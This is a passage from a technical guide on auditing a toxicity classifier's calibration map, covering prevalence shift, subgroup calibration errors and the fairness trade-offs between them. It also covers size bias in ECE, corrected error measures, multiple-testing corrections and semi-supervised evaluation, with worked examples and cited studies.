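Labels from the subset are the most direct way to find out whether the pooled map applies. Wu and Resnick suggest collecting a second calibration sample from one target dataset to see what stayed the same. Suppose the site labels 100 comments in each bin of the subset with the estimated prevalence of 17.2%:

| Score | Toxic in pooled sample (of 200) | Toxic in subset (of 100) | Odds in subset ÷ pooled odds |
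|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 4 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 16 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 40 | 14 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 90 | 33 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 and above | 150 | 66 | 0.65 |

A chi-squared test looks for differences of any kind. For each bin, it divides the squared difference between the two rates by the variance expected if they were equal:

p̄ (1 − p̄) × (1/200 + 1/100),

where p̄ is the toxic share of all 300 comments in the bin. The five results add up to 9.6. If the bin rates were equal, the sum would average 5 and would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time, so this test does not find a significant difference.

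The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is more sensitive here because it tests for differences in a consistent direction. The subset's sample contains 119 toxic comments. If the rates were equal, the expected number would be 139.7, the sum of 100 × p̄ over the bins. The standard error of the difference is 6.7, so the subset is about three standard errors below expectation, with a p-value of 0.002. This test would miss a subset whose rates are higher in some bins and lower in others, so the site should run both tests.

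The odds in the subset are lower by a similar factor in every bin. Label shift would produce this pattern, but the bin shares have already ruled out pure label shift for this subset. The site can still use the pattern by fitting the factor directly to its new labels. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does this for medical predictions by adding the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction. The constant is set so that the average prediction on a labelled pilot sample matches the share of positives there. For the 500 new comments, the constant is about −0.47, which multiplies all odds by about 0.62. The corrected map gives the subset a prevalence of 13.1%. Using the subset's own bin rates gives 13.0%, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

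A non-significant result does not show that the rates are equal, particularly with few labels, so the site should also estimate the error using the formula at the start of this section. Here the pooled map is 4.2 points too high, with a standard error of 1.4.

Much of this error cancels when the site compares two subsets with the same bin rates. If these rates apply to both the old and the new comment form from the previous section, the difference between the forms is 1.0 points, compared with 1.2 under the pooled map. The error doesn't cancel this way if the new form changes the bin rates, for example by prompting people to phrase their insults more politely. The site would need labels from both forms to rule that out.

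## Why a map that is right overall can be wrong for a demographic group

The five-bin map gives a probability of 0.45 to comments that score between 0.60 and 0.85, because 90 of the 200 calibration comments in that bin were toxic. Suppose the site splits those 200 comments by the demographic group of their authors:

| | Comments | Toxic | Share toxic | Error of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.05 too high |
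| Group B | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.20 too low |
| Both | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | none |

The map predicts 72 toxic comments for group A, which is 8 too many, and 18 for group B, which is 8 too few. These errors cancel, so a test that pools all comments with the same score cannot find them. The groups' rates of toxic comments differ by 0.25, or 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a site that checks many groups and bins will see some gaps this large by chance (see the next section).

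When the two groups' errors cancel in a bin, the smaller group has the larger error. Group B has a quarter as many comments in the bin as group A, so its error is four times as large. If group B wrote only 5% of the comments in the bin, an error of 0.20 for group B would be canceled by an error of about 0.01 for group A.

A site that removes comments when the map estimates more than a 50% chance that they are toxic would leave up everything in this bin, including group B's comments, 65% of which are toxic. This policy is lenient towards group B if the groups are defined by who wrote the comments, but it exposes group B to more abuse if they are defined by whom the comments are about.

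### Different prevalence

The groups' bin rates can differ even if the classifier treats both groups in the same way. Suppose toxic comments have the same mix of scores in both groups, and harmless comments do too, but toxic comments are more common in group B. As with label shift, the odds in every bin are then higher for group B by the same factor. In the fourth bin the odds are 0.65/0.35 for group B and 0.40/0.60 for group A, so the factor is 2.8. For the whole calibration set to fit this, group A must have written 824 of the 1,000 comments, with a prevalence of 26%, and group B the other 176, with a prevalence of 49%. The bin rates are:

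| Score | Pooled map | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 and above | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The pooled map's estimates are too low for group B in every bin. Averaging them over each group's scores gives an estimated prevalence of 29% for group A and 37% for group B. This 8-point difference is about a third of the true difference of 23 points. The map captured the same fraction of a change in prevalence in the previous section.

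A classifier can avoid this error without being told the group if its inputs reveal the group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* illustrates this. For each dataset, the researchers deleted half of the positive items from the group with the lower prevalence and trained an ordinary classifier without giving it the group. The training and test data had the same prevalences. The calibration gap below is the difference between the two groups' values of average label minus average prediction. The AUROC measures how well a second classifier could recover the group from the first one's internal representation.

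| Groups and label | Prevalence | AUROC for the group | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch women and men, high-level occupation | 0.20 and 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| US communities with fewer and more Black residents, high violent crime | 0.15 and 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| White and Black US defendants, reoffending | 0.24 and 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Taiwanese women and men, credit default | 0.12 and 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
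| US women and men, income above $50,000 | 0.06 and 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Women and men, fluid in the lungs on an X-ray | 0.21 and 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In the Dutch data, the average prediction was about 12 points too high for women and 10 points too low for men. The US income data have a larger prevalence gap (25 points) than the Taiwanese credit data but a smaller calibration gap. The income data's features include a person's role in the household, which separates husbands from wives, so the classifier could use sex indirectly. X-rays also reveal sex. The evidence covers only six datasets, and the researchers created much of the prevalence gap themselves by deleting positives. In the credit data, the calibration gap was zero before they deleted any.

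Hiding the group from a classifier can therefore make its probabilities worse. When the researchers trained the income classifier to remove nearly all information about sex from its representation, its calibration gap rose from 0.02 to 0.23, and its AUROC for income fell from 0.89 to 0.79. In the Dutch data, the gap doubled to 0.44.

### A score that is less informative for one group

Suppose both groups have a prevalence of 0.30, but the classifier saw few of group B's comments in training. It scores half of them as well as it scores group A's, and gives the other half random scores that fall equally often in each bin. Each of group B's bin rates is then halfway between group A's rate and 0.30:

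| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.85 and above | 0.75 | 0.53 |

A map built almost entirely from group A's comments would be too low for group B in the three lower bins and too high in the two upper ones, giving an ECE of 0.12 for group B. But its average prediction for group B would be exactly right, at 0.30, so the calibration gaps above, which compare averages, would not show the problem. The pattern across the bins helps to identify the cause. A difference in prevalence moves all of a group's rates in the same direction, while a less informative score brings them closer together.

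A score can be less informative for a group and still be calibrated for it if the model gives that group less extreme predictions. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) reports a case close to this. Using data from a national health registry, a model was trained on about 240,000 people to predict diagnoses of major depression from demographic information, then calibrated and tested on a second set of the same size. The overall root-mean-square calibration error was below 0.01. AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups, and the groups that were harder to predict tended to get less extreme risk estimates. The model could make this adjustment because its inputs described people's demographics. A single map applied to a text classifier's score cannot do so unless the score already reflects the group.

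Some groups in the registry were still clearly worse calibrated than others, and these tended to be small. Half the sample were cases and half were controls, which is far from the real prevalence of depression, so the predicted probabilities would need correcting before a clinic could use them.

Petersen and colleagues also studied reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia, 34% of whom reoffended within five years. The model had an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.05 overall. They checked 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 people in the test set, and found the uncertainty too large to say whether the model was fair. In a group of 100 people, the observed rate of reoffending alone is uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. The good overall result therefore did not show whether the risk estimates were right for any particular small group.

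### Features that the score leaves out

The original two-group example also has an explanation in which neither the author's group nor its prevalence matters directly. In the previous section, the fourth bin held equal numbers of jokes with swear words, 20% of them toxic, and polite insults, 70% of them toxic. Suppose group A wrote 96 of the 100 jokes and 64 of the 100 insults. Its expected number of toxic comments is

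96 × 0.20 + 64 × 0.70 = 64.

Group B wrote the other 4 jokes and 36 insults, so we expect 26 of them to be toxic. These are the numbers at the start of this section, even though the writer's group doesn't affect how likely a joke or an insult is to be toxic. A classifier that could distinguish jokes from insults would give them different scores, and the error would disappear without anyone recording the writers' groups.

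The same words can mean different things in different groups, and then a better reading of the text is not enough. A slur can be an attack when an outsider uses it and a friendly greeting between members of the group it refers to. To tell the two apart, a classifier needs to know the relationship between the author and the reader, which the comment may not reveal. Petersen and colleagues list this kind of missing information, which matters more for some groups than for others, as one reason models perform unequally.

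Binning can create a group error that the raw score did not have. In the top bin from the earlier example, 100 comments scored about 0.88 and were toxic 60% of the time, and 100 scored about 0.98 and were toxic 90% of the time. If these rates hold for both groups, but 30 of group B's 40 comments are among the lower-scoring ones, the toxicity rate in the bin is 0.68 for group B and 0.77 for group A, while the map gives both 0.75. Splitting the bin between the two scores removes the error. Errors from the causes described above would not disappear this way, so a site that finds a group difference should first check whether narrower bins reduce it.

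### Labels that are biased for one group

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose the recorded rate in a bin is 0.45 for both groups, but labellers catch 90% of group A's toxic comments and only 60% of group B's. If they never mark a harmless comment as toxic, the true rates are 0.50 for group A and 0.75 for group B. Judged by the recorded labels, the map looks equally well calibrated for both groups. A map built from group B's labels alone would have the same error.

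The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, with access to its risk scores, the data behind them and separate records of the patients' health. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score were automatically identified for the programme, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctor for a decision.

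Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. The algorithm was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care, and because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

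The score in this case ranks predicted costs rather than giving the probability of a yes-or-no label, but a calibration map can have the same problem. A prediction can be right about cost for both groups but wrong about illness for one. Recalibrating it against more cost data would not help, because the error comes from the choice of label. The depression study could have a similar problem, since its label is a doctor's diagnosis. If people in one group see doctors less often, their recorded rate of depression will be too low, and a model that matches that rate will look well calibrated.

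Missing labels can be as harmful as wrong ones. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) used language models to classify the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, and checked the answers against the voters' own reports. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave no usable answer for 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. The Black voters it labelled "Unknown" were 55 years old on average, five years older than Black voters overall. As a result, its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years (the true gap was 4.3 years). A calibration set labelled by a language model has the same weakness if the model leaves the hardest comments unlabelled. If those comments are unusually toxic in one group, that group's bin rates will be too low.

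### When the group is itself a prediction

Checking a map by group requires knowing which group each commenter belongs to, and a news site rarely knows this. It could guess from commenters' names, but wrong guesses make the groups look more alike. Suppose the guess is wrong for one in five commenters in each group, regardless of whether their comments are toxic. Of the 64 comments in the fourth bin that the site attributes to group B, half are really from group A. The toxic rate is 0.53 among these 64 comments and 0.41 among the comments in the bin attributed to group A. The site would therefore measure a difference of 0.11 between the groups, when the true difference is 0.25.

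Pipal and colleagues measured this effect using real party registration data. In their sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. When they assigned each voter the race that a classifier rated most likely, they underestimated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the classifier.

Counting each voter partly in each race, in proportion to estimated probabilities, instead of guessing a single race still understated the gap by 58% to 81%, depending on where the probabilities came from. Such probabilities usually come from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with the voter's surname with that of the voter's neighbourhood.

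Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 voters each have a 50% probability of being Black, and 500 of them are Black and 500 White. If 73% of the Black voters and 20% of the White voters are Democrats, there are 465 Democrats in total. Counting each voter as half Black and half White gives both races a Democratic share of 46.5%, which hides the gap. Of the 465 Democrats, 365 are Black, or 78%, although each had a 50% probability of being Black. The probabilities are calibrated across all voters but not among Democrats, which is the same problem the comment map had with group B.

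A newer estimator, BIRDiE, corrects for this by using the outcome, such as party, to refine the race probabilities. It assumes that people of the same race in the same place have the same chance of each outcome whatever their name. With BISG's probabilities it came close to the true gaps. Pipal and colleagues then recalibrated those probabilities by regression, fitting on one half of the sample and predicting the other:

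| | BISG | BISG, recalibrated | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct race, in % | 74.1 | 77.4 | |
| Squared error | 0.472 | 0.423 | |
| Gap in Democratic registration, in points | 55 | 63 | 53 |
| Age gap, in years | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.3 |

The recalibrated probabilities were better at predicting race but gave much worse estimates of both gaps. Adding answers from language models improved the predictions further, but the estimates of both gaps were still less accurate than with the original BISG probabilities. This was an exploratory check in one state, and Pipal and colleagues do not establish why the estimates got worse. They used regression, so a binned map might have done better or worse. But a binned map would also be fitted without using party or age, and a lower squared error would not show that it estimates differences between groups more accurately.

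### Calibration and equal error rates

Suppose the site solves the original problem and has the right probabilities for both groups. The groups can still experience different rates of mistakes. Take the example in which the groups differ only in prevalence, with the site removing comments that have more than a 50% chance of being toxic:

| | Toxic comments removed, A | Toxic comments removed, B | Harmless comments removed, A | Harmless comments removed, B |
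|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled map | 50% | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| Each group's own bin rates | 50% | 80% | 7% | 23% |

With the pooled map, only the top bin exceeds 50%, so the site removes comments in that bin for both groups. The groups have equal error rates because toxic comments have the same mix of scores in both, as do harmless ones. With the right probabilities, group B's fourth bin has a rate of 65%, so the site removes those comments too. It then catches more of group B's toxic comments, but it is also three times as likely to remove a harmless comment by someone in group B as one by someone in group A.

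An identity due to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova shows why such differences are hard to avoid. Let p be a group's prevalence, v the precision (the share of removed comments that are toxic) and m the miss rate (the share of toxic comments that stay up). The false-positive rate, or the share of harmless comments that the site removes, is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose precision is 0.7 and the miss rate is 0.3 in both groups. Among 1,000 comments with a prevalence of 0.3, the site catches 210 of the 300 toxic ones. At that precision, it removes 300 comments in total, including 90 of the 700 harmless ones, or 13%. Among 1,000 comments with a prevalence of 0.5, it catches 350 of the 500 toxic ones and removes 150 of the 500 harmless ones, or 30%. If precision and miss rates are equal but prevalence differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the site removes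 no harmless comments or catches no toxic ones.

This does not mean that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible, although many people read it that way. Petersen and colleagues point out that precision at one threshold is different from calibration. In the example above, the site could keep the right probabilities and use a threshold of 0.7 for both groups. It would then remove only the top bin, where the rates are 0.71 and 0.87, and the error rates would be equal again. However, it would leave up group B's comments with a 65% chance of being toxic, which its original rule would remove. With other scores, a single threshold that gives equal error rates may not exist.

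Calibration within each group conflicts with a stronger requirement called separation, which says that the distribution of predictions for toxic comments must be the same in both groups, and likewise for harmless comments. As with label shift, if the groups have different shares of toxic comments, the same prediction then cannot be right for both, unless the predictions separate toxic from harmless comments perfectly.

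Experiments in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* show the size of this conflict. For US incomes, training the classifiers to approximately satisfy separation reduced the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.08 but raised the calibration gap from 0.02 to 0.15. For reoffending, the error-rate gap fell from 0.15 to 0.04, while the calibration gap rose from 0.13 to 0.20. In the Dutch data, the error-rate gap was only 0.05 before this training, and calibration hardly changed.

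Petersen and colleagues argue against requiring separation of risk scores, because even scores equal to each person's true risk would usually violate it. Separation is still useful for a classifier that stays in use for years. If label shift changes the prevalence in one group, error rates at a fixed score cutoff stay equal across groups, while calibration by group is lost. Estimating prevalence, however, requires correct bin rates, which equal error rates don't guarantee. The pooled map in the example had identical error rates for both groups but underestimated the difference in their prevalence by two-thirds.

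### Differences within a bin

A map can also have the right rate for every group in every bin and still treat a group badly. Suppose the comments in the mixed top bin now divide as follows:

| | Toxic at about 0.88 | Toxic at about 0.98 | Whole bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.75 |

The map gives every comment in this bin 0.75, which is correct on average for both groups. But within the bin, the score separates only group A's comments well and carries no information about group B's. If the site split the bin to get sharper probabilities, it would give group B's comments 0.60 or 0.90, both wrong by 0.15. A test with the original bins would show no difference between the groups, so a site should repeat the test with narrower bins when it has enough labels.

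In the extreme case, a map gives everyone in a group that group's prevalence. These probabilities are calibrated for the group but useless for ranking its members, and they can determine who gets attention. Suppose two groups have a prevalence of 0.30. One gets the five-bin map's probabilities, and everyone in the other gets 0.30. A moderator who reads only comments with a probability of 0.45 or more will never read one from the second group, although toxic comments are just as common there. A milder version of this appeared in the depression study, where a clinic offering help to the people at highest estimated risk would reach the easily predicted groups first.

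## Comparing calibration error between groups of different sizes

Estimated ECE includes chance differences between predicted and observed rates, which tend to be larger in small samples. A small group can therefore look worse calibrated than a large one even when the map is equally good for both. Suppose the five-bin map is exactly right for groups A and B, and the site tests it on 1,000 new comments, 800 by group A and 200 by group B. Each group's comments are spread evenly across the bins, so every bin has 160 comments by A and 40 by B.

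Let σ be the standard error of the observed share of toxic comments in a bin. If the sampling errors follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring the sign, is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding. Ignoring the sign folds the negative half of the curve onto the positive half. For the two groups this gives:

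| Bin rate | Standard error, A | Average gap, A | Standard error, B | Average gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 0.08 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 0.45 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.055 |

Averaging over the bins gives an expected ECE of 0.022 for group A and 0.044 for group B, even though the map is perfectly calibrated for both. Group B's expected ECE is twice as high because the group has a quarter as many comments. Group B would have a higher ECE than group A in about nine tests out of ten.

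The bell curve is a poor approximation for the lowest bin, where we expect only 0.8 toxic comments among group B's 40. The bin contains no toxic comments 45% of the time, and the toxic share is more than two standard errors above its expected value twice as often as the bell curve implies. The formula still gives almost exactly the right average gap, 0.018. But if the bin held only five comments, the formula would give 0.050 when the correct average is 0.036. Intervals for such bins should use the binomial distribution.

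### Real errors of the same size

The artefact shrinks when the map has real errors that are large compared with the noise. If the true error in a bin is e, the average measured gap is

σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Suppose the map is off by 0.03 for both groups in the fourth bin. The average measured gap is then 0.040 for group A and 0.067 for group B. If the map is off by 0.20 for both, the average is 0.20 for both.

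Sadatsafavi and colleagues showed this with data from 40,830 heart-attack patients, using models that predict death within 30 days. Their error measure is the same as ECE, except that it uses a smooth curve instead of bins. A model built on 8,830 patients had an average error of 0.0130 when they tested it on 500 others, and 0.0044 when they tested it on 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.0120 in the smaller test. The error of a worse model, built on 500 patients, fell much less, from 0.0194 to 0.0159.

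*The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports a similar result for a very poorly calibrated language model. Its average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 sentences and 0.240 in samples of 500. The sampling bias was small compared with the calibration error, although estimates from 50 sentences varied far more. Audits of histogram-binned maps are especially prone to this artefact because such maps should have little calibration error overall.

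### The skin-lesion study

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, encountered the problem while auditing a network that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. They used a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photos, 1,494 of them with a recorded skin tone. Light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. They trained and tested the network 25 times on different splits of the photos.

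The network ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures, including ECE, were significantly worse for dark-skinned patients. The differences disappeared when Ricci Lara and colleagues replaced the full light-skinned test set with random subsets of it, each the same size as the dark-skinned test set. Most of the calibration measures also differed significantly between the full light-skinned test set and a small subset of it, even though the same network scored both.

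A smaller test set also has less power to detect a real difference, which could explain why the gap between the groups disappeared. To separate the two explanations, Ricci Lara and colleagues generated a million artificial cases with known true probabilities. ECE rose as they reduced the test set to 10% of its original size. The effect was clearest when the scores were perfectly calibrated and weakened as they made the calibration worse.

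These experiments show that test size alone can produce a gap like the one in the photos, but not that the network was equally well calibrated for both groups. The numbers imply only about 70 dark-skinned cases in total, or about 14 per test set if each held a fifth of the photos. The 25 test sets also overlapped, so they provide much less evidence than 25 independent samples would.

For very small groups, Ricci Lara and colleagues suggest measuring how much Platt scaling improves the Brier score or log loss. In their artificial data, the improvement depended little on the size of the test set. But they fitted the Platt curve to all patients together, so it mostly reflects the larger group. An error that affects only the smaller group may leave the curve almost unchanged, and the measure would then miss it.

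### Choosing a measure for groups

Petersen and colleagues set out three requirements for a calibration measure that compares groups:

- It should not depend on how well the scores separate positives from negatives.
- Its expected value should not depend on the number of test items.
- It should allow a meaningful comparison of groups with different prevalence.

The Brier score fails the first requirement because it also measures sharpness. Ordinary ECE fails the second and does not fully meet the third, because labels vary more when the positive rate is near one half. With 100 test items in a bin, noise adds 0.040 to the average gap at a positive rate of 0.50, but only 0.011 at a rate of 0.02.

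Petersen and colleagues recommend measuring calibration by the squared error minus its sampling variance, with the number of bins adapted to the data and at least ten items in each bin. In their simulations, this measure depended less on sample size than the others they tried. A binned map doesn't need adaptive bins, because the site can test each group in the map's own bins. Using the same bins for every group also keeps the comparison fair, since adaptive bins would be fewer and wider for a small group, which can hide errors.

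Changing the type of bin does not remove the artefact. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited risk models for 16 diseases on artificial patients. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and insurance, and by three combinations of these, which gave 78 groups per disease, or 1,248 in all. They computed each group's ECE with ten equal-width bins and with ten equal-mass bins. The two versions ranked the groups almost identically (correlation 0.96), but the average ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-mass bins. For one group, the two versions differed by 0.069.

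The close agreement in ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions overestimate calibration error in small groups. The median group had 308 test patients. If its rates were spread like those of the comment map, a perfectly calibrated group of this size would have an average ECE of about 0.05 with ten equal-mass bins. Noise could account for much of the measured error and some of the agreement.

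Roy and colleagues also measured the error in each group's worst bin, which averaged 0.341. Ranking the 15 characteristics and three combinations by this measure gave a correlation of only 0.65 with ranking them by ECE. They value the measure because a low average can hide one bad bin. But the largest of ten noisy errors is even more sensitive to group size than their average, so a site should not compare it between groups without a correction.

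### An audit procedure

The site should choose the groups, the bins and a minimum number of labels per group before looking at the results. It then needs fresh labels, as in any test of the map. The most useful output is a table of the signed gap in each group and bin, which is the share of toxic comments minus the map's probability. Group size does not bias these gaps, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel on average.

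Suppose the fresh comments in the fourth bin repeat the earlier pattern, with 64 toxic comments out of 160 for group A and 26 out of 40 for group B. The toxic rates are then 0.40 and 0.65, and the map's probability is 0.45, so the gaps are −0.05 for A and +0.20 for B. The exact 95% interval for A's rate, 0.32 to 0.48, contains the map's probability, but the interval for B's rate, 0.48 to 0.79, does not.

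When the bins are too small to judge separately, the average signed gap over the whole group is more precise. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average, so *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also reports a recalibration slope, found by fitting a line to the log-odds within the group. The slope is 1 when the predictions are calibrated and below 1 when they are too extreme.

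The site can then summarise each group with the corrected squared error. If the map is perfect for both groups, the measures behave like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ECE | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Average squared gap | 0.0009 | 0.0034 |
| Average squared gap after subtracting sampling variance | 0 | 0 |
| Standard error of the corrected squared gap | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| Standard error of the average signed gap | 0.013 | 0.026 |

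The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. A corrected value of zero is still compatible with a typical error of about 0.07 for group B and about 0.035 for group A. Individual results will often be negative, and the site should leave them that way, because replacing them with zero would raise the average again, especially for small groups.

The site can report ECE for readers who expect it, as long as it also reports the ECEs that would arise by chance if the map were perfectly calibrated. To estimate these, it draws an artificial label for each test comment, which is 1 with the probability given by the map, and computes both groups' ECEs from these labels. It repeats this several thousand times. In the example, group B's ECE would be 0.022 higher than group A's on average, and more than about 0.05 higher in 5% of the runs, so an observed difference of 0.03 would not be unusual.

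This simulation tests whether the map is perfect for both groups. The site can instead shuffle the group names among the comments in each bin to test whether the groups have the same rates of toxic comments, even if those rates differ from the map's. Shuffling preserves the number of comments from each group and the number of toxic comments in each bin.

Matched subsampling, as in the skin-lesion study, is easier to explain. The site repeatedly draws 40 of group A's 160 comments in each bin and averages the resulting ECEs. If the map is well calibrated, both groups' ECEs are then too high by a similar amount. Matching only the total number of comments would not be enough if the groups had different mixes of scores.

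Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) warn in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that matching can greatly reduce statistical power when the smaller group is very small. In the fourth bin, a true difference of 0.25 between the groups would be significant about 81% of the time with all the comments, but about 61% with one matched draw. Averaging over many draws recovers some of the lost power. The corrected squared error uses every comment, so matching is better as a check than as the main analysis.

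### Intervals and many groups

Petersen and colleagues prefer to give each group its own interval rather than run a single test of whether the groups differ, so that experts can judge which differences matter. They compute each interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the group's test items with replacement and recomputing the measure each time.

Bootstrapping reintroduces the size bias. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that ignoring the sign of the error inflates it again in every resample, which shifts the interval upward, and that an interval for an average absolute error never includes zero. The corrected squared error is also affected, because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the sample, and the usual correction removes only the added noise. With fixed bins, the bootstrap values therefore centre on the uncorrected squared error. Petersen and colleagues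 summarise each group by the median of 200 such values, which may partly explain why the worst-calibrated groups in their depression study tended to be small. Subtracting the sampling variance twice in each resample centres the values on the corrected squared error.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a correction for average absolute error. They shrink all the measured gaps by one factor, chosen so that applying the folding formula to the shrunken gaps reproduces the measured average. If that average is no higher than noise alone would produce, the corrected error is zero. In their simulations, the correction removed 52% to 66% of the bias for perfectly calibrated models, depending on how they drew the curve. For the better heart-attack model, it lowered the estimate for 500 patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still above the corrected estimate of 0.0039 for 32,000. The correction therefore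 reduces the advantage of large groups but doesn't eliminate it.

Auditing more groups makes a chance finding more likely. With ten groups and five bins, there are 50 gaps to test. If the map is perfect and the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one gap will be significant at the 5% level. The difference between groups A and B in the fourth bin was 2.8 standard errors, which has a p-value of about 0.0045. This would be strong evidence if the site had planned only that comparison, but the largest of 50 independent differences would be at least this big about 20% of the time by chance.

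Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The site sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It flags the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, along with all smaller ones. With 50 tests, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.001, so a p-value of 0.0045 would be flagged only if several others were also small.

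A gap between groups may be non-significant only because a group was too small. In the KAISEN audit, the largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any disease. But the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more, so this result is little evidence either way about whether the model treats age groups equally. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was below the corresponding detection limit. Some of these gaps were still significant, so the limit is only a rough guide.

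The site should publish the same figure for its map. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 2.8 standard errors. In the fourth bin, this is 0.11 for group A and 0.22 for group B, so finding no significant error for group B does not rule out an error of 0.20.

### Using unlabelled comments when a group has few labels

A site may have only a few labelled comments from a group but thousands of unlabelled ones. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled data in a method called semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME). SSME requires several classifiers for the same task and models the joint distribution of their scores separately for toxic and harmless comments. It first guesses the missing labels from each comment's average score. It then alternates between estimating the two score distributions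 from the current guesses and using those distributions to update each unlabelled comment's probability of being toxic. Finally, it draws labels from these probabilities many times and averages the resulting ECEs.

Across five two-category tasks, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, SSME's estimates of ECE were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. The next best method was off by 3.8. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for toxic comments and for a task that predicts whether a molecule inhibits a coronavirus:

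| Labels | Toxicity, labels alone | Toxicity, SSME | Molecules, labels alone | Molecules, SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.85 | 2.35 | 7.44 | 3.38 |
| 50 | 3.99 | 2.26 | 3.66 | 3.41 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 3.44 |

SSME was much better than using the labels alone when there were 20 labels. At 100, its advantage had almost gone for toxic comments, and it was worse for molecules. Its error barely changed as labels were added, which suggests that most of the error comes from the model of the scores rather than from a shortage of labels. The toxicity classifiers had true ECEs between 4.9 and 10.6 points. If a binned map had an ECE of 2 points, an error the size of SSME's would be as large as the ECE the site wants to measure.

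The method also seems to work for demographic groups. In a test on emergency-department records with 20 labels in total, it reduced the error of group estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with estimates from labels alone. These figures average over ECE and three other measures. The labels-only estimates were easy to beat, because a group with no labels got the estimate for all patients.

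A more basic objection is that SSME assumes the same set of scores implies the same chance of label 1 in every group, which is what a calibration audit is supposed to test. Shanmugam and colleagues fit one model to all patients and then apply it to each group's scores. Suppose the site's classifiers all give similar scores, and SSME correctly estimates that 45% of all comments in the fourth bin are toxic. It would apply 45% to both groups and find no error, although the true rates are 40% and 65%. A classifier that distinguishes jokes from insults could reduce this problem, but the site would need labels from group B to check whether it did.

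SSME can therefore help a site decide which groups to examine first, but a low estimate from it is not evidence that the map is right for a group. Labelling more comments from the smaller group is safer. Another 120 comments by group B in each bin, or 600 in total, would make the two groups the same size and their estimates equally precise. If group A already has enough labels, the site can spend its whole labelling budget on group B.

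## Correcting the map for groups

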